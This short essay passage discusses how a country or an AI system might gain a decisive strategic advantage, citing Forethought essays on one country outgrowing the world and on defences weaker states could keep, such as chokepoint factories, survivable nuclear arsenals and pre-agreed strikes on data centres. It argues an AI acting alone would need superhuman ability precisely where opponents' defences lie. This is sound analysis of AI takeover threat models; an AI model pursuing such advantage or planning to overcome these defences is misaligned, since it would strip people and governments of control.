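A system's strategic advantage depends as much on what its opponents still hold as on its own abilities. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes a route to a decisive strategic advantage without fighting, in which the country that leads in AI grows until its economy dwarfs everyone else's. The essay is openly speculative and sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force. In another essay, Forethought considers how less powerful countries could keep their influence. They could build factories, robots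 and semiconductor plants that the leader needs, and keep nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. They could also agree in advance that they may destroy the leader's data centres if it cuts off their access to AI.

None of these defences requires the defender to be more intelligent than the leader's AI. A nuclear arsenal deters an opponent who is better at mathematics, persuasion and hacking, unless those abilities let the opponent disable it. To gain a strategic advantage, a jagged system would therefore have to be superhuman in the areas needed to overcome its opponents' defences, and the opponents can partly influence which areas those are.

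The country in Forethought's first essay also differs from an AI acting alone because it has people to run its factories, command its army and notice when its models make foolish mistakes. Its AI could therefore be quite jagged without the country having the same weak points. A government or company that controls such a system may come within reach of a decisive strategic advantage well before the system could gain one on its own.
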